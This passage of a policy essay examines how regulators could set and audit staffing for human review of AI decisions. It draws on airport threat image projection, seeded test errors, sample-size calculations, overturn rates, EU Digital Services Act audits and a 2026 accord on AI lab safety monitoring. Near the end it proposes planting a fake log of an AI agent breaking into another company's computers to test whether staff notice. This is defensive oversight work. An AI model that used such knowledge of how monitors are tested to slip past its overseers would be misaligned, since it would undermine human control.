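An employer could meet any of these rules with staff who barely look at the cases. A fixed-crew rule is the easiest to satisfy this way because it only requires people to be present, so a pilot who is asleep still counts towards the legal crew.

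A workload cap at least gives the employer less reason to hurry reviewers, because once they reach their daily limit, working faster doesn't allow further cuts to the team. But reviewers might still accept the AI's answer after ten seconds and spend the rest of the six minutes on something else, especially if the AI is nearly always right.

So a cap needs some measure of whether people are catching errors. The smear rule requires rechecking negative slides and adjusts each screener's limit based on the results. Moderators and fraud investigators could be tested with seeded cases, since they would otherwise see too few known errors for anyone to judge their work.

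### A floor that can come down

Many of these objections are weaker if an employer can lower the required minimum by passing a test, as NuScale did. For a review team, the default could be a cap on cases per reviewer, based on the time people needed before AI. An employer that wanted a higher cap would test the new arrangement alongside the old one on similar cases. The regulator would decide in advance how much worse the new results could be, as the MASAI researchers did for interval cancers.

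It must be possible to pass the test. The railroads told the court that the "as safe or safer" standard was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", and the judges replied that the railroads had offered nothing to support this. The worry is reasonable if the FRA expects accident statistics. To rule out a 20% increase in accidents with reasonable confidence, a railroad would need data on around 400 accidents with each crew size, so it would have to rely on simulators and studies of what each crew member does instead. Review teams are easier to test because errors are much more common than train crashes and employers can add known errors to the queue.

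An employer that runs its own test may choose easy cases or put its best reviewers on the smaller team. The regulator should therefore choose the cases, or at least be able to inspect them, and it needs staff to do this. The Dutch central bank's small team of anti-money-laundering supervisors could hardly assess a new test for every software update at every bank. Charging applicants for the hours staff spend on their applications, as the NRC does, would help pay for the work.

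Approvals should also expire. A test shows how one version of the software performed on one year's cases, and both the software and the cases can change. Permission that lasts for decades becomes hard to withdraw, as the FAA found with its Citation exemptions. A smear screener's personal limit, by contrast, is reassessed every six months. Under a similar deadline for AI-assisted review, an employer would have to produce new evidence to keep its smaller team, or the original cap would return.

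If a regulator lowers the staffing minimum and has to raise it again after a failed test, the employer may no longer have enough people to meet it. A content moderator can probably relearn the job within weeks, but a radiologist needs years of training. In fields like radiology, the regulator might have to lower the minimum in small steps, so that any shortage after a failed test is small enough for the employer to fill.

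## What audits show whether human review still works?

A smaller review team can pass a test and get worse later, because the software changes and the reviewers get used to trusting it. An employer that wants to know whether its reviewers still catch errors has to keep testing them. Airports have done this for years by showing security staff fake guns and bombs in X-ray images of real luggage.

### Fake bombs in real bags

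Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds which ones a colleague should search. They see real bombs so rarely that an airport can't judge them by the bombs they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a form of seeded testing, which works like this:

1. The software picks a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb.
2. It merges this with the image of a passenger's bag, matching the colours and brightness so that the object seems to be inside.
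3. The screener, who doesn't know it is a test, passes the bag or marks it as suspicious.
4. The software tells the screener whether they spotted the fake, and records the result.

A screener's hit rate is the share of fake threats they spot. The average at one European airport was 88% (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. The fakes may also make screeners better at the job, since people tend to miss things that rarely appear, and the fakes make threats appear more often.

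The hit rate means less if screeners can recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from the airport, and the screeners found 34% unrealistic. In some, the software had made the threat appear to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, the threat looked real but was in an unlikely place, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

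If screeners spotted all of these unrealistic fakes, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean they spotted only about 82% of the realistic ones. A real attacker would probably hide a bomb even better. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners, because those who do well on the fakes also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

Screeners rated 8% of the images with fakes in closed bags as unrealistic, against 65% of those with fakes among loose items in a tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting fakes in bags more often, but keeping some in trays so that screeners don't stop paying attention to trays.

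In the UK, an outside company supplies the threat items for airport tests and checks the resulting images on behalf of the aviation regulator and the transport department, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. QinetiQ is that company, so it is hardly a neutral judge of how well this works, but using an outside supplier does make it harder for an airport to set itself an easy test.

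### Putting known errors in a reviewer's queue

A social network or a bank could test its reviewers in much the same way. It would take a case with a known right answer, attach a wrong suggestion from the AI, and put it in a reviewer's queue. The suggestion has to be wrong because a reviewer who would judge the case correctly without the AI may still follow it. The company also has to cancel the reviewer's decision before it takes effect, so that a bank, for example, doesn't report a made-up case of money laundering to the authorities.

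The hardest part is finding good test cases. Most will be past mistakes that somebody noticed, perhaps after a complaint. If investigators have always overlooked a certain type of fraud, the test won't include it, and a team could score 95% while missing every case of it. Reviewers can also recognize old cases as tests. A moderator who sees a post about last year's election in today's queue will guess why it is there.

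Reviewers can score well by rejecting too much. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible outcomes of a screener's decision, depending on whether the bag contains a threat and whether the screener flags it. A screener who flags every bag has a perfect hit rate, but the airport then has to search every bag.

Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 cases a month, and the AI is wrong in 20 of them. One reviewer catches 90% of the errors but also overturns 10% of the AI's correct decisions. That leaves 100 wrong decisions, five times as many as the AI made alone. The other catches 80% of the errors but overturns 1% of the correct decisions, which leaves about 14 wrong. The employer therefore has to include cases the AI got right in the test and count how many of them the reviewer gets wrong.

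### How many test cases are enough?

If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of missing none of n seeded errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 5% and 60 seeded errors, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if a reviewer catches all 60, the employer can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%. With no misses, this upper limit is about 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 1% takes 300 seeded errors, all of them caught. One miss in 60 raises the limit from 5% to about 8%.

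Comparing two teams takes more cases. If their true catch rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of test cases each team needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 in the sample-size formula gives a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference and a one-in-20 chance of finding one where none exists. An audit needs 196 cases per team to distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 80%, and nearly 700 per team to distinguish 90% from 85%.

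Collecting 200 test results is practical for a team but not for each reviewer. In the running example, 100 reviewers each handle 1,000 cases a month at six minutes a case. If each reviewed two test cases a month, the employer would get 200 results a month from 20 hours of work. At that rate, collecting 200 results for any one reviewer would take more than eight years.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) advises airports to pool enough results before judging a screener and to allow for how difficult each image was. Even after 100 fake threat images, a hit rate of 88% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. An airport could fairly retrain a screener who scores 60%, but would be wrong to rank one who scores 86% above one who scores 84%.

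Frequent testing can also raise the catch rate it is meant to measure. If real errors turn up once in 1,000 cases, adding a few test errors a month makes errors several times more common, and reviewers may look harder. That extra attention is useful if the tests never stop. An employer that tests its team for only one month a year will probably measure a better catch rate than it gets in the other 11.

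### Reviewing a random sample again

Seeded tests measure how well reviewers handle errors that the employer already knows about. To look for other errors, the employer can have a second person judge a random sample of finished cases without seeing what the AI or the first reviewer decided. The sample should include cases that no person has looked at.

In the running example, software alone decides 900,000 of the million cases that arrive each month. Suppose a reviewer rechecks 1,000 of these and finds five errors. That suggests 4,500 errors a month, although with so few findings the true number could be from about 1,500 to 10,500. Even the low end is far more than the assumed 400 errors that the team lets through in the cases it reads. From this 100-hour check, the employer would learn that it should probably move some reviewers to different cases.

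But the second reviewer makes mistakes too. If they wrongly disagree with 2% of the correct decisions, they will report about 25 errors in the sample instead of five. A third person has to settle the disagreements, which takes little time because there are only 25. This step can't catch errors that the second reviewer also misses, perhaps because everyone on the team learned the same wrong rule.

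### What a low overturn rate can mean

Employers usually have some figures on human review without running tests, because their systems record what reviewers do. The most tempting figure to rely on is the overturn rate, the share of the AI's decisions that reviewers change. The table shows three invented reviewers who each handle 1,000 cases and overturn the AI's decision in 1% of them.

| Reviewer | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
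|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good AI | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Inattentive, with a poor AI | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Overturning cases at random, with a good AI | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A manager who sees only the overturn rate can't tell these three reviewers apart. A falling rate is equally ambiguous, as it was when the American radiologists came to accept more of the blood clots that the AI flagged. Setting reviewers a target for overturning the AI would be a mistake, because they could meet it the way the third reviewer does.

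Time per case is a good measure for catching the worst reviewing. At Cigna, the average of 1.2 seconds was strong evidence by itself that doctors weren't reading the claims. A longer time proves much less, because the system records how long a case was open, not whether anyone was reading it. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who approves half their cases in ten seconds each and spends almost 12 minutes on each of the others averages six minutes.

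Successful appeals come from people outside the organization, so they can reveal errors that all its reviewers missed. But most people who appeal had a post removed or a claim refused, so appeals reveal little about what reviewers wrongly let through. The number of successful appeals can also fall even if reviewers make just as many errors, for example because the appeal form is hard to find. And if the AI that made the decision also handles the appeal, it may well repeat its mistake.

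### What the EU makes platforms publish

Outsiders can rarely run these checks and have to rely on what companies disclose. The EU's Digital Services Act requires more disclosure than most laws. Online services have to report on their moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The largest services, with at least 45 million users a month in the EU, have to report every six months and include information on their moderation teams, such as their qualifications and languages.

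These reports let anyone follow the size of TikTok's EU team. But the law doesn't require platforms to publish how many of the software's errors their moderators catch, or how long moderators spend on each case. The error rates are also only as reliable as the sample used to calculate them, and TikTok's sample seems to consist almost entirely of posts it had already found.

Two other tools in the Act might reveal more. Approved researchers can access platforms' internal data to study certain risks, and could in principle use it to recheck a random sample of decisions. Employees can report harmful practices to the European Commission anonymously, so a moderator who has to clear a post every ten seconds could send the Commission the internal figures.

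### What the EU's auditors found

Each of the largest services must also have an independent audit every year, at its own expense, and publish the results. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round, which included 23 services. Auditors gave 19 of them a negative opinion overall. A service can evidently get a negative overall opinion for failing a few duties, since only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% the year before.

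Complaint handling got worse, though. Auditors gave negative opinions to 24% of platforms on promptly telling users the outcome of their complaint and their other options, up from 15%. There were so few platforms that this is a rise from about three to five. The most common problem was delay. A larger share, 43%, failed the requirement to tell people who had reported illegal content what the platform had decided and how to challenge it. People who don't know they can challenge a decision are less likely to try, so a low number of successful appeals is weak evidence of good moderation on those platforms.

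Platforms did much better on the rule that qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, with 90% getting a positive opinion from auditors. This rule comes closer than any other in the Act to requiring human review, but it doesn't require staff to catch a set share of errors. A platform could presumably pass even if its supervisors approved nearly everything the software proposed.

Auditors also use different methods to reach their opinions. An auditor can check that a company has a procedure and follows it, or can test cases to see whether the results are right. KPMG found that the reports didn't consistently explain which approach the auditors had used for each duty. The difference matters a lot for a review team, because a company can have a good written procedure for reading complaints that nobody has time to follow.

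Some audits found gaps in the figures on moderation. Auditors gave three services negative opinions on the duty to report on their moderators and on accuracy in each language, and gave seven more positive opinions with comments. Some services had not broken down the accuracy of their automated tools by language. That breakdown would help settle whether Meta's employees are right that its AI struggles outside English. The auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because the European Commission was still investigating so many aspects of them.

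### What the Oversight Board wants from Meta

When Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would take over more of its moderation, Aswad and colleagues, the co-chairs of its Oversight Board, called on technology companies to audit their language models regularly, based on the models' actual performance, and to use what people find to retrain them. They also want Meta to publish its test results, including those from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and to show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

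The co-chairs also call for independent oversight, whether people or software do the moderating, and offer the Board for the job. They don't ask Meta to keep a minimum number of reviewers or to publish how many errors reviewers catch, which makes sense if the software's final decisions are what matter. But auditing those decisions requires skilled reviewers who can judge whether a post in Amharic or Burmese broke the rules, and Meta will find audits harder to run if it has dismissed those reviewers.

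The Board is also in an awkward position because Meta created it. The Board can press for these audits in public, but its request lets Meta choose which results to share.

### The White House commitments

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump, promising to check their own models more formally. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor who also assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

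The accord had no dates, but in December the companies promised to set up the internal teams and choose their outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also due to announce a plan for their technical controls by then and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

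None of the reported commitments states how many reviewers a company must have, either on the internal team or elsewhere checking the models' work. A company could keep its promise with a team of two, or cut the staff who investigate misuse while hiring an auditor. The auditor would assess whether the controls work, and a good one might well ask whether enough people are watching the alerts, but the companies haven't promised to publish the answer.

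Seeded tests would suit this kind of audit. The auditor could put a fake record in the logs that staff monitor, showing an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, then see whether anyone raises the alarm and how long it takes. The accord asks companies to make sure that monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and a seeded test would be one of the more direct ways to check.

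### Tying staff numbers to the catch rate

With these tools, a regulator could base the legal workload of a review team on how many errors the team catches. In the running example, the scheme might work as follows:

1. Each month an outside body supplies 200 new test errors, and the employer spreads them across the team's queue along with cases the AI got right.
2. The team should catch at least 80%. If it catches fewer than 150, which allows for some bad luck, it takes another test the next month.
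3. If it fails again, the workload cap falls from 1,000 cases per reviewer a month to 900. The employer then needs 111 reviewers instead of 100.
4. The outside body also rechecks 1,000 random cases that no person saw. If too many are wrong, the employer has to send more cases to people.
5. An employer that wants a higher cap tests it on part of the team and compares the results with the rest.

A team that catches 80% of errors would fail about one test in 30 by chance, so a team that fails is tested again. A team that has slipped to 70% would fail both tests about 86% of the time. The scheme is much worse at detecting small declines, since a team that catches 75% would pass about half of its tests.

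The fourth step stops an employer from getting around a simple workload cap by letting software decide more cases alone. The fifth would let staffing fall when AI actually makes the work easier. Suppose the employer wants to raise the cap to 1,250 cases, so that 80 reviewers are enough. If it tests each part of the team on 700 errors and each catches the same share, around 85%, it could rule out a fall in the catch rate of more than about four percentage points. The test would take under 140 hours of reviewers' time and could save 20 salaries.

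### How the scheme could fail

Writing the test errors would probably take more work than reviewing them. If an expert needs an hour to write each convincing error and confirm the right answer, 200 a month would be more than a full-time job. The outside body would be tempted to reuse old errors, and the employer would be tempted to train its reviewers on them. A high score would then show that the team had learned to recognize the test errors, like a screener who looks for guns that float at odd angles.

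Adding reviewers may not help a team that fails an audit. Reviewers who follow the AI because it is nearly always right might follow it just as readily with 10% fewer cases. Hiding the AI's suggestion until they have made their own judgement, or giving them practice without it, could work better. A regulator should probably let the employer choose the remedy and lower the caseload cap only if the next audit results are no better.

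The scheme could also penalise an employer for improving its AI. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, 80 easy to spot and 20 hard. Reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, so they catch 80 in total and let 20 through. A new version of the AI stops making the easy errors. The same reviewers now catch 8 of the remaining 20, so their catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, even though only 12 errors get through instead of 20.

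If the test errors match the new AI's errors, this team will fail, and the employer will have to hire people because its software got better. If the test keeps the old mix of errors, the team will pass, but mostly by catching mistakes the AI no longer makes. The regulator could limit how many errors get through instead of setting a minimum catch rate. But it would have to estimate that number from random rechecks, and rechecking 1,000 cases would turn up about two errors with the old AI and one with the new.
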